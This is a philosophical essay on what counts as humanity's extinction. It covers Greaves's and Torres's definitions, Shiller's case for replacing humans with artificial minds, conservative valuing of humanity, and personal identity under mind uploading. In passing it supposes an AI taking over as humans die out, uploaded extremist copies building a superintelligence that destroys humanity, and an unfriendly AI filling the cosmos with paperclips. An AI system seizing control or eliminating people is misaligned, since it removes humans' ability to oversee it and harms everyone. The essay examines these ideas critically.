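A world run by unfeeling machines might still contain good lives. In a footnote, Greaves considers a non-sentient AI that takes over as humanity goes extinct, then creates large numbers of other beings with high welfare. She says this need not be an existential catastrophe, because the more fundamental aim is for many beings to live well throughout the long future. The footnote is in tension with the wording of Candidate Definition 1.2. Suppose the non-sentient machines fill the galaxy with contented animals that think very little. No being in that world is both intelligent and sentient, so the definition implies an extinction, even though the aim in the footnote might be fully met. This suggests that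 the capacities in the definition are a rough and potentially misleading guide to where good lives are likely to come from.

The definition also requires a judgement about how much of each capacity is enough. Torres imagines a decades-long volcanic winter that kills every human but spares the chimpanzees. Chimpanzees come from Earth, have feelings and are surely intelligent to some degree, so on a literal reading of Candidate Definition 1.2 no extinction has occurred. Greaves's explanation of why intelligence matters gives her a sensible reply, since chimpanzees have no technology that could multiply their numbers or take them into space. Setting a threshold for sentience is harder. Uploads with the intellect of a thousand engineers and the inner life of a mouse would be intelligent and sentient, but Greaves mentioned sentience because humans have an unusually high capacity for well-being.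 Nobody has a scale for deciding how far that capacity could fall before the uploads stopped counting.

Although the threshold is vague, there may be a definite fact about whether an upload is conscious at all. If the uploads in the two-century case definitely have experiences, or definitely have none, then there is an answer to whether humanity in Greaves's sense survived, but people don't know it. Researchers who agree that consciousness matters differ widely over how likely uploads are to have it. The concept is still coherent despite this uncertainty, but a government deciding whether to permit uploading might find it as hard to use as a vague one.

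### The Problem of Bad Extinction

Torres's Problem of Bad Extinction is a different kind of test, because the successors may have every capacity on the list. In it, copies of an uploaded religious extremist destroy humanity and then flourish. The uploaded mind runs on a computer, so it thinks orders of magnitude faster than people do, and its copies share a past but have different futures. They build a superintelligence and go on improving themselves until they are as far above humans intellectually as humans are above guinea pigs, keeping the extremist's beliefs throughout. Torres expects readers to doubt that such clever beings would keep these beliefs, and appeals to Bostrom's own "orthogonality thesis", which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goals.

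Under the 2002 definition, this is not an existential catastrophe. The species criterion gives the more natural answer here, just as the broad sense does for *Gedanken experimentus*. Torres adds that humanity's entire lineage has gone, but this is not quite right, because the copies derive from a human mind. Defenders of the broad sense therefore cannot exclude the copies by requiring that successors descend from people, which makes the case harder for them. Candidate Definition 1.2 does not exclude the copies either, if they are conscious. Yet Torres notes that Bostrom regards such a takeover as an existential risk, so a defender who wants to agree with him needs another reason to exclude the copies.

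One possible reason is that the successors have bad values. A cosmos full of copies of one extremist closely resembles a shriek, Bostrom's 2002 term for a future that realises only a narrow band of what was possible and desirable. Torres concedes in a note that the copies' potential is intact only on something like the transhumanist understanding of potential. This large concession means that the original case does not refute Bostrom's whole definition. Ord might say that fanatics do not respond to moral reasons, but people usually hold human fanatics responsible for their actions, which suggests that fanatics are still moral agents.

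The case is easy to repair, however. Suppose the first upload is kind and open-minded, and its copies become as varied as any human society. While building a power station, the copies release a poison that kills every human being. The copies, whose values are fine, mourn for a thousand years and then flourish for the next million.

Counting the killing as part of the catastrophe would cover the accident too. But Greaves explains that people who call an event an existential catastrophe are thinking primarily of its effects across the whole future, not of the harm within the event itself. A plague might kill all but ten million people, whose descendants then rebuild everything within a few centuries. This would be the worst disaster in history, but not an existential catastrophe under the usual definitions, because humanity recovers its potential. A defender of the broad sense can consistently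 treat the uploads' accident the same way, as billions of deaths followed by a full recovery. Many people will still see a difference, because human beings survive the plague and none survive the accident. If that difference matters in itself, the broad sense leaves something out, perhaps an attachment to human beings as such.

Consent matters a great deal to whether a change is just, but it does not determine whether the change is an existential catastrophe. A defender might appeal to consent to distinguish the extremist's takeover from the two-century case, where nobody coerced anyone. But nobody consents to natural selection, so requiring consent would make *Gedanken experimentus* a catastrophe again. Everyone might also agree to upload into machines that, unknown to them, produce no experience. By Greaves's definition, this would be an existential catastrophe even though everyone agreed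 to it.

Torres's revised definition, which refers to populations "that we care about", counts the takeover as existential insofar as people do not want such successors to destroy them. Most readers would expect that answer. But someone who shared the extremist's faith and welcomed the takeover could use the same definition to conclude that it was not existential.

Torres also suggests that the effort to build "friendly" AI would be pointless if bad extinction were not a problem, but this goes too far. Someone who cared only about the long-run future and not at all about the human species would still want to prevent an unfriendly AI from filling the cosmos with paperclips. The Problem of Bad Extinction concerns only cases in which the killers go on to have a future worth having.

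### Shiller's argument for replacement

If good successors could take humanity's place without an existential loss, perhaps better ones should. Shiller (2017), in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, argues that they should, and his version involves no massacre and no fanatics. The argument can be put in five steps:

1. People will be able to create artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way they wish, including consciousness, emotion and creativity.
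2. It will be comparatively easy to leave out human failings such as ageing, cruelty and arbitrary prejudice.
3. Where people can greatly improve the well-being of future generations at comparatively low cost to themselves, they should do so, even if this changes who will exist.
4. Land, energy and effort are finite, and would do more good if they sustained these artificial beings than if they sustained humans.
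5. So once such beings are possible, people should engineer the extinction of the human race and devote its resources to them.

Shiller assumes the first two steps and argues mainly for the third, which he calls the Future Beneficence Principle. He starts from the more familiar principle that it is wrong to gain a little now by making future generations much worse off. Most people think it wrong to profit from warming the climate, for example, even if those who suffer from it would never have been born otherwise. Because the choice changes who exists, it may make no particular future person worse off, so the wrong must lie in choosing a future with less well-being over one with more. But a generation that declines to create a better future makes the same choice, so Shiller sees no clear line between the two principles. He adds that a duty to avoid harm, with no balancing reason to do good,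 might forbid most large policies, because most of them do some harm in the far future.

Shiller proposes a gradual extinction without force or suicide. He imagines each generation having fewer children until no humans are left, with the last people enjoying the company of their artificial progeny. He calls replacement "the good and decent thing" to do, but he does not claim that anyone should lose the right to have natural children or that a species that refused would be doing wrong.

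One objection is that imperfection makes lives deeper. He replies that designers could give artificial beings as much imperfection as is good for them, and that humans are unlikely to have the ideal amount by luck. Another is that humans add to the world's diversity. He replies that artificial beings could be more varied than humans, and that if the species had value in itself, a token number of humans could remain in small communities.

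Shiller's remaining opponent proposes that people use technology to improve themselves instead of making way. Shiller replies that human bodies did not evolve to be easy to fix, and that even perfected humans would need food and space. This is a fair reply to someone who hopes for improvement through medicine and gene editing. It is much weaker against uploading, because an upload needs no farmland. If people survive the transfer, they could join the better-off population themselves. Erler calls this a "benign" extinction, in which humanity disappears but its individual members survive. They might keep their cruelty and prejudices, so Shiller could still prefer minds designed from scratch.

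### Accepting the conclusion or rejecting a premise

Shiller remarks that his paper can be read as a *reductio*, an argument that discredits its assumptions by deriving an unacceptable conclusion from them. He challenges sceptics to choose which assumption to reject. They could deny that people can create artificial minds, or that anyone could know they had done so. They could also hold that something in human beings is irreplaceable, or that people owe little to future generations, which he considers an extreme view.

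Finneron-Burns chooses the second option. She presents Shiller's conclusion as a version of what follows from Bostrom's and Ord's view. *Homo sapiens* will almost certainly die out eventually, so if only its abilities matter, people should perhaps concentrate on making sure that something else has those abilities before then. She avoids this conclusion by including human bodies in her definition of humanity, and admits that doing so requires explaining why bodies matter. Shiller thinks that appealing to their naturalness would be ad hoc. In *Why prevent human extinction?*, Fanciullo gives Shiller some indirect support by arguing that humanity itself has no value beyond the welfare of future lives.

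Some people welcome the idea of replacement. Tech Policy Press' *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* describes a symposium on the "worthy successor" that Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, hosted in a San Francisco mansion in 2025. He uses the term for a posthuman intelligence so capable and morally valuable that people would gladly let it, rather than humanity, determine the future of life. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) finds that such ideas have gradually gained momentum and that some of their supporters explicitly oppose human torment and destruction. To someone who already thinks species membership is morally irrelevant, reluctance to be replaced can look like prejudice. Shiller compares it to bias in favour of one's own sex or race.

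Others want successors but don't want humanity to end. Danaher, in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, argues that artificial offspring could make present lives more meaningful by providing a "collective afterlife", human-like lives that continue after people now alive have died. Andrea Lavazza and Murilo Vilaça proposed AI successors as insurance in case climate change or a pandemic ends humanity. Erler objected that the effort might be better spent on preventing extinction. Lavazza and Vilaça replied in *That’s Why is Worth Continuing to Think About Our Successors* (2024) that this is compatible with their approach. They consider human life full of value and don't see its imperfection as a reason to hasten its end.

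These intermediate positions are possible because the broad sense does not imply Shiller's conclusion. Someone can believe that successors would carry humanity on without believing that humans have a duty to make room for them. The duty comes from the Future Beneficence Principle and the claim that resources are too scarce for both humans and their successors. Many existential risk researchers have reason to doubt the scarcity claim, since they expect a surviving civilisation to settle space. Shiller allows for a token human population, and eight billion people on one planet would be a token population in a civilisation that filled the galaxy.

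The broad sense also gives a strong reason against replacing humanity in a hurry. If the new minds turned out to feel nothing, the result would be an existential catastrophe by Greaves's definition, and there might be nobody left to recognise the mistake. Shiller grants that people can very reasonably doubt whether they could ever know that they had created artificial minds. But he points out that this doubt does not settle the moral question, and that a better understanding of minds might remove it.

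The *reductio* could refute the broad sense by itself only if it used a case in which the successors are certain to flourish and the last humans depart willingly and in comfort. Bostrom's and Ord's definitions imply that such a case is not an existential catastrophe, whether or not anyone had a duty to bring it about. Shiller would welcome it as a utopia, while Finneron-Burns would say that humanity had ended.

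## If what is lost is humanity as a particular valued thing

In Shiller's utopia, the last humans depart willingly and their successors live better lives than they did. A reader who still feels that something has been lost cannot be worried about intelligence or welfare, because the successors have more of both. Shiller suspects that this feeling is prejudice. Another explanation is that people value humanity the way they value an old friend. A woman may have come to love her friend for his wit and kindness, but she now loves him in particular and would not exchange him for a wittier and kinder stranger.

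### Keeping a good thing when a better one is on offer

The philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) defended this attitude in general terms in *Rescuing conservatism*, arguing for a bias towards keeping valuable things even when people could replace them with something more valuable. Cohen was a socialist, and this conservatism has little to do with party politics. He distinguished two forms of it. In particular valuing, a person values something as the particular valuable thing it is, and not just for how much value it contains. In personal valuing, she values it because of its special relation to her.

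*Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement* (Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu, 2016) gives examples of valuing something as a particular thing and of valuing it personally. Suppose builders could put up a finer version of the Great Pyramid of Giza, but only by demolishing the original and using the same spot. Someone who values the old pyramid as a particular thing has a reason to leave it standing. A family that keeps a barely usable dining table because a dead relative built it values the table personally, and it need not be good in any other way.

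Cohen thought both kinds of valuing apply to human beings. One reason to preserve them is that they have a certain kind of value, and another is "that they are us". He did not want genetic manipulation to remove all of people's bad features, including envy, and conjectured that these are "part of the package" that people cherish. Cohen could therefore grant Shiller that artificial beings would live better than humans, with exactly as much imperfection as was good for them, and still object to replacing humans with them.

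Other considerations can outweigh the bias. If the replacement is good enough, it may be right to accept it and fitting to mourn what was lost. A conservative of this kind could believe that universal uploading would end humanity and that this would be a real loss, but that people should still do it. She need not consider the end of humanity an existential catastrophe, because most of the future's value might survive it.

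In *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, Quigley (2024) offers a plainer basis for the bias, which is that people become attached to the valuable things in their lives and breaking an attachment is painful. This makes the reason to preserve things less mysterious, but it may also make that reason too weak to cover slow change. In the two-century case, each generation grows up attached to the people around it, with whatever edits and implants they have. If the change is slow enough, perhaps nobody has to give up anything they are attached to.

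Johann Frick applied the conservative attitude to humanity as a whole. He holds that humanity has final value, meaning value for its own sake and not only for its usefulness to someone. His view helps explain why most people want humanity to last for a very long time, but few want to pack as many people as possible onto the planet at once. If the only reason to avoid extinction were to have more happy lives, it would make no difference whether trillions of people lived at the same time or over many ages. In Frick's view, someone can cherish a thing without wanting more instances of it.

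Finneron-Burns thinks that this explanation blurs the difference between humans and humanity. People who cherish the Great Sphinx don't need to build a second one. But if they should cherish individual humans, then by the same reasoning they don't need to create new ones, and humanity will die out. Frick told her he does not intend this conclusion. She suggests that humanity is more like a forest. People who care about a forest don't need to plant other forests, but the forest does need new trees to replace those that die.

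The comparison with a forest fixes Frick's argument but limits its force against Shiller, who was willing to leave a token number of humans in small communities. A small, well-tended wood is still a wood, so if humanity's final value requires only that humanity continue and flourish, those communities might be enough, and artificial successors could replace nearly everyone else. Someone who sees the communities as a sad remnant wants more than humanity's continued existence, and may want people to keep a central place in what happens next.

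Frick also described a world in which each human generation starts from scratch, unaware that earlier ones existed. He wrote that the species survives there, but "a lot of what we mean by 'humanity' is lost". The uploads in the two-century case have kept most of what is missing from that world. If a connected history is a large part of what has final value, uploading might preserve more of that value than the survival of human beings who know nothing of earlier generations would.

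### Whether humanity deserves to be kept

Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, argues that conservatism supports human survival less strongly than its defenders have claimed, partly for reasons from population ethics. Frick's view appeals to people who think that creating a happy person does not in itself make the world better, many of whom regard adding happy lives as neutral. But on the neutral view, adding lives can also cancel out other good things that come with them. Humanity cannot survive without a great many new lives, so someone who accepts neutrality cannot conclude that survival is better overall just because humanity has final value.

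Mogensen also doubts that humanity is a fitting object of the conservative attitude. Cohen wanted to conserve things that are valuable on the whole, and he excluded unjust social arrangements even if they had some good in them. People have distinctive and valuable abilities, but they are also capable of profound evil and of ignoring it in others. The philosopher Robert Nozick wrote in 1989 that after the Holocaust it "would not be a special tragedy" if humankind ended. On one reading, he meant that humanity no longer merits the kind of concern people have for the Grand Canyon or a great painting.

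A conservative who values other species has a further reason for doubt. Mogensen cites evidence that over the past 500 years mammals, birds, reptiles and amphibians have gone extinct at least as fast as during the five great mass extinctions. At that rate, the losses could reach a comparable scale in as little as three centuries. New species may eventually evolve, but they would not make up for the loss to someone who wanted to keep the existing ones.

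These objections are strongest against particular valuing, which requires the thing to be good. Personal valuing doesn't require this, so the family's table may be ugly, and a man may be glad that his disreputable family has not died out. But only the people who stand in the relation have personal reasons. If humanity is worth keeping because "they are us", humans have a reason to keep it, but an impartial observer of the kind Greaves had in mind does not.

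### On the side of human beings

Bernard Williams's *The Human Prejudice* (2006) argues that there is no cosmic point of view from which human beings could be either important or insignificant, so people need not worry about how they look from one. Someone who favours human beings may think only that they are more important *to us*, not that they are more important absolutely. Williams notes that this is hardly surprising, since we are human.

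Critics call this attitude speciesism and compare it to racism and sexism. Williams thought it had a different structure. When racists have to justify themselves, they usually appeal to something that would be relevant if it were true, such as a supposed difference in intelligence. By contrast, "It's a human being" seems to work as a reason without further support. If people hear that human beings are trapped in a burning building, they send all the help they can without first asking about the victims' mental abilities. Williams admitted that this difference does not prove the attitude is free of prejudice. But he pressed the critics to explain why rationality or self-awareness should matter. If they answer that people care about these properties, the same answer can be given for being human.

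Williams also imagined humans meeting an alien species. *A Sensible Speciesism?* (Grau, 2016) describes a version in which the aliens are wiser and better than humans and conclude that the universe would improve if humans were removed. Williams suspected that people who value only rationality or self-awareness would have no good grounds for resisting. Others could appeal to loyalty to their species, much as a cultural group might resist a stronger group that wanted to absorb it. He knew that such loyalties have often come with lies and violence, but he did not think this discredited all loyalty of this kind.

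Julian Savulescu replied with a version of the fire in which the human beings in the building are permanently unconscious. Hardly anyone thinks this fire calls for every available fire engine, so in the original case people were probably responding to the fact that the victims were persons, beings with capacities such as self-awareness. Pugh and colleagues add a second version, with a permanently unconscious human in one room and a benevolent, intelligent extraterrestrial in another. They think a rescuer who can reach only one room must save the extraterrestrial.

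Grau reports that Savulescu also argued that the difference in structure is accidental, since a racist could treat race as a reason that needs no support. Grau replies that Williams was describing how these attitudes work in practice, not how they have to work, and that an accidental fact about people can still be deep. This is a fair reading of Williams, but it leaves him with a fact about human psychology, which may not be enough for someone who wants to know whether to be loyal to the species.

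Savulescu's fire example shows that being human does not by itself justify a full-scale rescue, but being human may still matter. Pugh and colleagues, including Savulescu, allow that a rescuer might permissibly choose a human person over an equally capable extraterrestrial when both are in danger. They tentatively trace this to the shared biological and cultural history in which humans together developed the capacities that make them persons. This partiality is weak and applies only after someone has met their duties to persons of every kind.

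We can't learn much about uploading from these cases because an upload, unlike an extraterrestrial, has a human past. If a shared history justifies partiality, it seems arbitrary to withhold that partiality from an uploaded neighbour who went to the same school and lived through the same war. Pugh and colleagues' claim that people share this history with all and only the members of their species is true only because nobody has uploaded yet.

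It is harder to say whether Williams's loyalty would extend to uploads, since it relies on the ordinary idea of a human being, which nobody has had to apply to them. Suppose firefighters learn that a burning building contains only a computer running four hundred uploaded people. Some would go in as soon as they heard there were people inside, while others would first want to know whether the uploads were backed up. Until such cases are familiar, people's reactions to them are poor evidence of what the idea of a human being covers.

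### Who has to come after us

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler gave a reason for caring about humanity's future that depends less on loyalty. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), he asks readers to suppose that they will live a normal lifespan but an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. In a second case, taken from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, nobody dies early but everyone is infertile. Scheffler argues that in either world many people would lose confidence in the value of what they do. A scientist seeking a cure still decades away would have little reason to continue, and even reading and conversation might seem less worthwhile. He concludes that the value people find in their own lives depends on the existence of future strangers more than they usually realise.

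The survivors in Scheffler's argument are human, but they may not need to be. Suppose that in the infertile world, a society of uploads, or of the artificial offspring Danaher proposed, will carry on after the last human dies. Historians and mathematicians would still have readers who could build on their work, but a midwife would have nobody to teach, and an athletics coach or a cook might not either. The cancer researcher's successors would not need her cure, because uploads don't get tumours, though she might take some comfort in knowing the disease was gone.

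These projects depend on somebody who can take them up and has a reason to. Some also need successors whose bodies are hungry, clumsy or mortal in roughly the way ours are, but none requires the successors to be *Homo sapiens*. Belonging to the species is not enough either, since Frick's forgetful generations belong to it and could not continue anybody's work. Scheffler's argument from projects therefore supports wanting successors who inherit human practices, but gives little reason to insist on biological ones. In later work he added that many people love humanity and want it to survive for its own sake. That reason may well exclude uploads, depending on what counts as humanity surviving.

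### Bodies, culture and flourishing

Finneron-Burns defines humanity as "human bodies with reason, culture, and flourishing", which excludes uploads however capable they are. She draws on Williams to explain why bodies matter. It can matter to humans that their own kind writes the symphonies, because they feel kinship with that kind, even though it makes no difference from the point of view of the cosmos who writes them.

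The appeal to kinship is a better answer to Shiller than the claim that human flesh has some special worth, but kinship doesn't always depend on having a human body. A woman whose father has uploaded may feel closer to him than to any stranger with a living body. She may be wrong to feel this if the upload is not really her father, but that is a question about personal survival, which kinship with the species does not settle.

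Cyborgs raise a different difficulty, since Finneron-Burns does not say how much of the body a person has to keep. One patient might have a living brain in an entirely artificial body, while another has a living body that an artificial brain controls. Many people would more readily recognise the first as a fellow human, even though the second is much more human by weight, since the brain makes up only about two per cent of an adult's mass.

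If "human body" means a living organism of the species *Homo sapiens*, the second patient probably qualifies and the first is doubtful. The definition then has the same problems as the species criterion. If the term means whatever gives people a human way of life, with a face, a sense of touch and an appetite, a good artificial body might qualify, but so might a simulated one. Mogensen imagines billions of uploads whose minds and virtual bodies are much like those of present-day people, and asks whether they are human in some meaningful sense. Finneron-Burns has to say they are not, and her appeal to kinship does not explain why.

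Including flourishing in the definition of humanity causes a separate problem. Both Hell on Earth and a painless extinction would then end humanity, so someone who finds the first far worse, as most people would, could not say that it is worse for humanity.

The definition also fits poorly with Finneron-Burns's point, at the end of her paper, that the good of humanity can conflict with the good of individual humans. Preventing a climate disaster, for example, might require sacrifices so great that people suffer so that humanity can continue. The conflict is real if only some of them suffer. But if the sacrifices left nobody flourishing, then by her definition they would cause the end of humanity, which they were meant to prevent.

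She includes flourishing because she wants the definition to reflect what people value about humanity. For a conservative, this is a mistake. Cohen's view depends on the difference between a thing and its good qualities, as does the woman's love for her friend. If the good qualities are part of the definition, humanity can never be in a bad state, and nobody could remain loyal to it through a terrible century. It would be simpler to define humanity as human bodies with reason and culture, which still excludes uploads, and to say separately that its survival is good only if people flourish.

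### Mortality as part of what people are

Death, like envy, can be part of the humanity that people cherish. Schuster and Woods (2021), in *The Existential Roots of Existential Risk*, complain that researchers use "existential" to mean only that the whole of human existence is at stake, and ignore the philosophical tradition that made the word famous. They argue that Bostrom treats mortality as a problem for people to solve by becoming posthuman. Existential philosophers such as Heidegger and Simone de Beauvoir treat birth and death as conditions of human life that each person has to interpret and respond to. On this view, people can care about things as they do partly because their time and powers are limited. Schuster and Woods conclude that Bostrom's plan for avoiding catastrophe would "de-existentialize the human".

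A transhumanist could accept this description and ask what is wrong with it. Schuster and Woods discuss an opponent from the political left, the philosopher Ray Brassier, who asks what is reasonable about accepting birth, suffering and death as given. He argues that human life already depends on tools and machines, so there is no natural balance for technology to upset. Schuster and Woods answer that people have no obligation to remake themselves, even if nothing forbids it. This is a sensible reply to anyone who thinks people are rationally required to remake themselves, but it does not show that those who freely chose to do so would lose their humanity.

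Part of the disagreement comes from treating mortality as a single thing. Uploads are still mortal, because their hardware can fail. If the existential condition requires only that a life can end and that the person living it knows this, an upload who expects to live for ten thousand years still meets it. But she may lose the human timetable, in which people grow up, age and usually bury their parents. Someone could reasonably value that timetable, which is more specific than finitude.

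Cohen's conservatism does not clearly favour keeping death. In *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013) argue that his view gives no sweeping objection to enhancement and may support enhancements that preserve valuable human features. In their later chapter, they give longer life as an example, because ordinary ageing takes away mental, sensory and physical abilities that people value. A conservative could therefore have a reason to stop a person's ageing, to keep her as she is, or to let her grow old, to keep a mortal way of life.

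### Which changes a valued thing can survive

In the Good Robot podcast episode *Transhumanism and Existential Risk with Josh Schuster and Derek Woods*, the two critics ask what existential risk researchers are trying to protect, given that humans may become something else over a long enough period. Anyone who wants to conserve humanity faces the same question. A particular thing can often survive a great deal of change, and deciding to value it does not determine how much.

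Two people can value the same old building, and refuse to exchange it for a better one, yet disagree about what would destroy it. At the Ise shrine in Japan, builders replace the halls with new timber ones about every twenty years, and visitors still regard the shrine as ancient. Someone who cared about the original wood would say the shrine was lost centuries ago. In a medieval cathedral, one conservator may want to keep a worn carving because a mason cut it in 1250, while another may want to replace it so that the front looks as the mason intended.

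A language has no original material to preserve. Parents in Gaul and Italy taught their children to speak as they did, and over many centuries Latin became French and Italian without any generation giving it up. We can say either that Latin died or that hundreds of millions of people speak its modern forms. A scholar who values the language of Virgil will regret the change, but someone who valued being able to talk to his grandparents lost nothing by it.

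In these examples, a person's reason for valuing something helps determine which changes would end it, at least for her purposes. Uploads who remember and continue humanity's history may preserve humanity if she values it for that connected history, but not if she values embodied and mortal life. She can then use the idea of humanity's end consistently, but two people who both say they want to keep humanity, and not merely something equally good, may still disagree about whether a given future keeps it.

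Mogensen describes two standards that might settle such disagreements. He expects conservatives to count future beings as human if they were similar enough in mind and body to people alive now, and to exclude radically alien descendants. This standard fits Cohen's attitude, but it depends on which generation applies it, and a conservative in the year 1300 would have drawn the line around different people. The second standard is for people who care most about the values that will govern the future. They might accept very alien descendants if the changes leading to them, especially changes in values, could be endorsed. This standard leaves room for growth, but it is no longer conservative, because it could allow the loss of everything people now cherish.

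The second standard also requires someone to endorse the result. A conservator who restores a cathedral can judge the work afterwards with the same tastes she had before, but people who edit their minds may also change how they judge the result. Those who have removed envy or the fear of death might approve partly because they no longer have those feelings, while people who have not yet had the edit might reject it out of ordinary fear of the unfamiliar.

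The same difficulty affects the dispute between Williams and his critics over enhancement. Williams warned that hopes for self-improvement can come close to a hatred of humanity. Pugh and colleagues reply that enhancement aims to improve human nature, not replace it wholesale, so it need not express hatred of what people are now. This is convincing for a drug that sharpens memory. But to distinguish improving a thing from replacing it, one must already be able to tell whether the thing is still there afterwards, which is what the two sides dispute in the case of the uploads.

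## Whether people who upload or rebuild themselves have died

A woman whose father uploaded himself last week wants to know whether he is alive, and she may not care whether humanity has turned into something else. The upload has his memories and his temper, and it asks about her children. If the upload is her father, he has done something like moving to another city, but if it is only a very good likeness, he died in the clinic and she has not begun to mourn him.

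Resemblance does not settle whether the original person has died. In *Mind Uploading*, David Chalmers (2014) imagines a twin who matches him molecule for molecule and has the same kinds of experience. If someone kills Chalmers and spares the twin, Chalmers is dead, though the twin's survival might be some consolation. Exact likeness is therefore different from numerical identity, which means being one and the same thing. A theory of personal identity tries to explain what makes someone now numerically identical to someone who existed earlier.

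### What a person has to keep

Animalists hold that each of us is a human organism, so a person lasts as long as the organism does. Sauchelli, in *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, notes that animalists disagree about corpses. Some think the organism has to be alive, while others think a dead body is still one of us, which would mean that people can exist after they die. On both views, an organism can replace its matter and continue to exist, as ours do all the time, so long as its internal organisation is continuous enough.

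Other philosophers tie survival to the brain. Suppose surgeons move a woman's brain into a new body. Many people feel she would wake up in the new body. To an animalist, the operation looks more like donating a liver, and the woman stays behind with an empty skull. On the brain view, she goes wherever her working brain goes and ceases to exist when it stops working for good.

According to psychological theories, the woman goes with her brain because it carries her mind, so she might also survive in anything else that did. For her to survive, an overlapping chain of memories, intentions, beliefs and character has to continue. Sauchelli lists several points on which these theories differ, including which mental states count, how many have to carry over, and what has to connect them. If a theory requires the states to stay in the same brain, it counts against surviving an upload as much as the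 brain view does.

Having someone's memories is probably not enough to be that person. *Cryonics, euthanasia, and the doctrine of double effect* describes Bernard Williams's example of Charles, who seems to remember the life of Guy Fawkes, who helped plot to blow up the English Parliament in 1605. Everything Charles reports that historians can check is correct. Most of us would still hesitate to call him Fawkes, and one natural explanation is that Fawkes's experiences did not cause Charles's memories in the right way. An upload's memories do come from the original's, through the scan, so the example counts against the upload being the same person only if a scan is the wrong kind of cause.

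Some philosophers believe that identity is a further fact beyond physical and psychological continuity, perhaps because each person has an indivisible soul. Derek Parfit, whose work has dominated the subject since the 1970s, rejected this. *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* (Weir, 2024) explains his alternative by comparing people with nations. Once historians know how far England's population, territory and institutions continued through the Norman Conquest of 1066, there is nothing more to learn about whether it was still the same nation. Parfit thought the same was true of persons. He concluded that identity is not what matters, and that people can reasonably care, to a modest degree, about the continuities themselves.

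One way to upload a person would be destructive scanning, in which technicians freeze the brain, slice it thinly, record the neurons and connections in each slice, and load the result into a computer model. Another would be gradual replacement, in which tiny robots each attach to a neuron, learn to imitate it, and then take its place. Copying a brain while leaving the original alive would need a much finer scanner than any now in prospect. The table assumes that these procedures work and produce conscious minds, since a person whose successor feels nothing has arguably died.

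| What matters for survival | Gradual neuron replacement | Destructive scanning | Copying that leaves the original alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| A living organism | Survives while the rest of the body lives; dies if machines replace that too | Dies | Survives as the original; the copy is someone new |
| A functioning brain | Dies at some stage, unless the devices can become parts of the same brain | Dies | Survives as the original; the copy is someone new |
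| Psychological continuity | Survives | Survives, if a scan is the right sort of cause | Unclear, because both are continuous with the earlier person |
| A further fact, such as a soul | Nobody can tell | Nobody can tell | Probably survives as the original |
| Parfit's view that identity is not what matters | The continuities that matter are still there | The continuities that matter are still there | The continuities that matter are there twice over |

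### Replacing a brain one hundredth at a time

Chalmers uses gradual replacement to argue first that uploads would be conscious. He imagines circuits taking over a patient's brain piece by piece, each doing exactly what the tissue did, so that she behaves as she always has. Her consciousness could vanish suddenly, fade, or stay. If it vanished suddenly, a single neuron, or a part of one, would make the difference between a full mental life and none. If it faded, she might at some stage see only in black and white while sincerely insisting that nothing had changed. Chalmers finds both outcomes hard to believe, so he concludes that consciousness would probably stay.

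This is an argument from implausibility, and people can be badly wrong about their own experience. Some patients blinded by damage to the visual cortex insist that they can see. But they walk into furniture, and the damage plausibly affects their judgement. The patient with the circuits would have no such malfunction to explain her mistake.

The argument about identity concerns a man called Dave, who has one per cent of his brain replaced each month for a hundred months:

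1. Each month's Dave is the same person as the previous month's Dave.
2. If that is true of every month, the Dave of month 100 is the original Dave.
3. So the fully uploaded Dave is the original Dave.

Step 2 relies on the logic of identity, by which if *a* is *b* and *b* is *c*, then *a* is *c*. To support step 1, Chalmers points out that a critic who thinks a particular one per cent replacement is fatal can be asked about smaller and smaller replacements, down to a single neuron. If losing one neuron could kill Dave, the ordinary death of brain cells might be killing all of us without our noticing. A critic can also reply that identity comes in degrees, or is indeterminate somewhere along the series.

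Chalmers adds that Dave could stay awake throughout. His experience would then be continuous, which suggests a single stream of consciousness and therefore a single person. Speeding up the process from years to hours, or from hours to seconds, does not seem to matter in principle. At the limit, the whole brain is replaced at once, which is destructive uploading. Chalmers is reasonably confident that people would survive gradual uploading. He leans towards thinking they would also survive instant uploading, but he would hesitate to try it.

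Weir objects that the fact about dying neurons supports only the first replacement. He thinks he could survive having one per cent of his brain replaced by a Lego brick, because people survive head injuries of that size, but it does not follow that he could survive with a brain made entirely of Lego. Unlike Lego, circuits do the work of the tissue, but relying on that difference assumes that keeping the function keeps the person, which is the point in dispute.

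This is a good objection to treating the argument from gradual uploading as a proof. But the later Lego bricks would be fatal because they leave too little of the brain working. With the later circuits everything still works, so someone who thinks they would be fatal has to give another reason. An animalist or a brain theorist can answer that living tissue is what matters. The argument is therefore much harder to answer for people who have no theory yet than for people who already hold a biological one.

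Weir also reports two objections from Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider, who wrote about the metaphysics of uploading in 2012. Chalmers had remarked that friends and relatives would come to accept gradual uploading as survival. Corabi and Schneider reply that relatives would react the same way to a replica they could not tell from the original, so their acceptance is not evidence of survival. They also object to the appeal to a single stream of consciousness, because there might be experience at every moment of the process even if the early experiences were Dave's and the late ones belonged to a new mind that had displaced him. Calling the stream "continuous" does not rule this out if the word only means that there are no gaps, and it assumes the conclusion if the word means that the experiences all belong to one person.

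A philosopher can also accept gradual uploading and reject scanning. Many people think a ship survives having its planks replaced one by one over the years, but that a duplicate built from scratch is a different ship. *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading* defends this position by appealing to immanent causation, in which a thing's earlier states cause its own later states rather than changes in something else. In gradual replacement, the old and new parts work together at every stage. In scanning, technicians record the brain and use the record to make something else. This distinction is principled, though it seems odd that a person's survival should depend on whether his neurons were replaced over a day or all at once.

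Wang (2026) rejects every form of uploading with a paradox. If the upload is not conscious, its continued existence is pointless, and if it is conscious, that consciousness belongs to "it" and no longer to "me". Optimists deny the second claim, so it needs a separate argument. Wang argues that consciousness depends on the concrete conditions of the particular system that produces it and so cannot be transferred to another. If this is right, an upload might well be someone, but could not be the person who was scanned.

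### One father and two uploads

Suppose a clinic scans Dave without harming him. Chalmers calls the man who walks out BioDave and the mind on the computer DigiDave. Nearly everyone would let BioDave keep Dave's house and friends, presumably because they think he is Dave. But if DigiDave is not Dave while BioDave is alive, it is hard to see how killing BioDave could make DigiDave Dave. This suggests that an upload made by destructive scanning is not Dave either.

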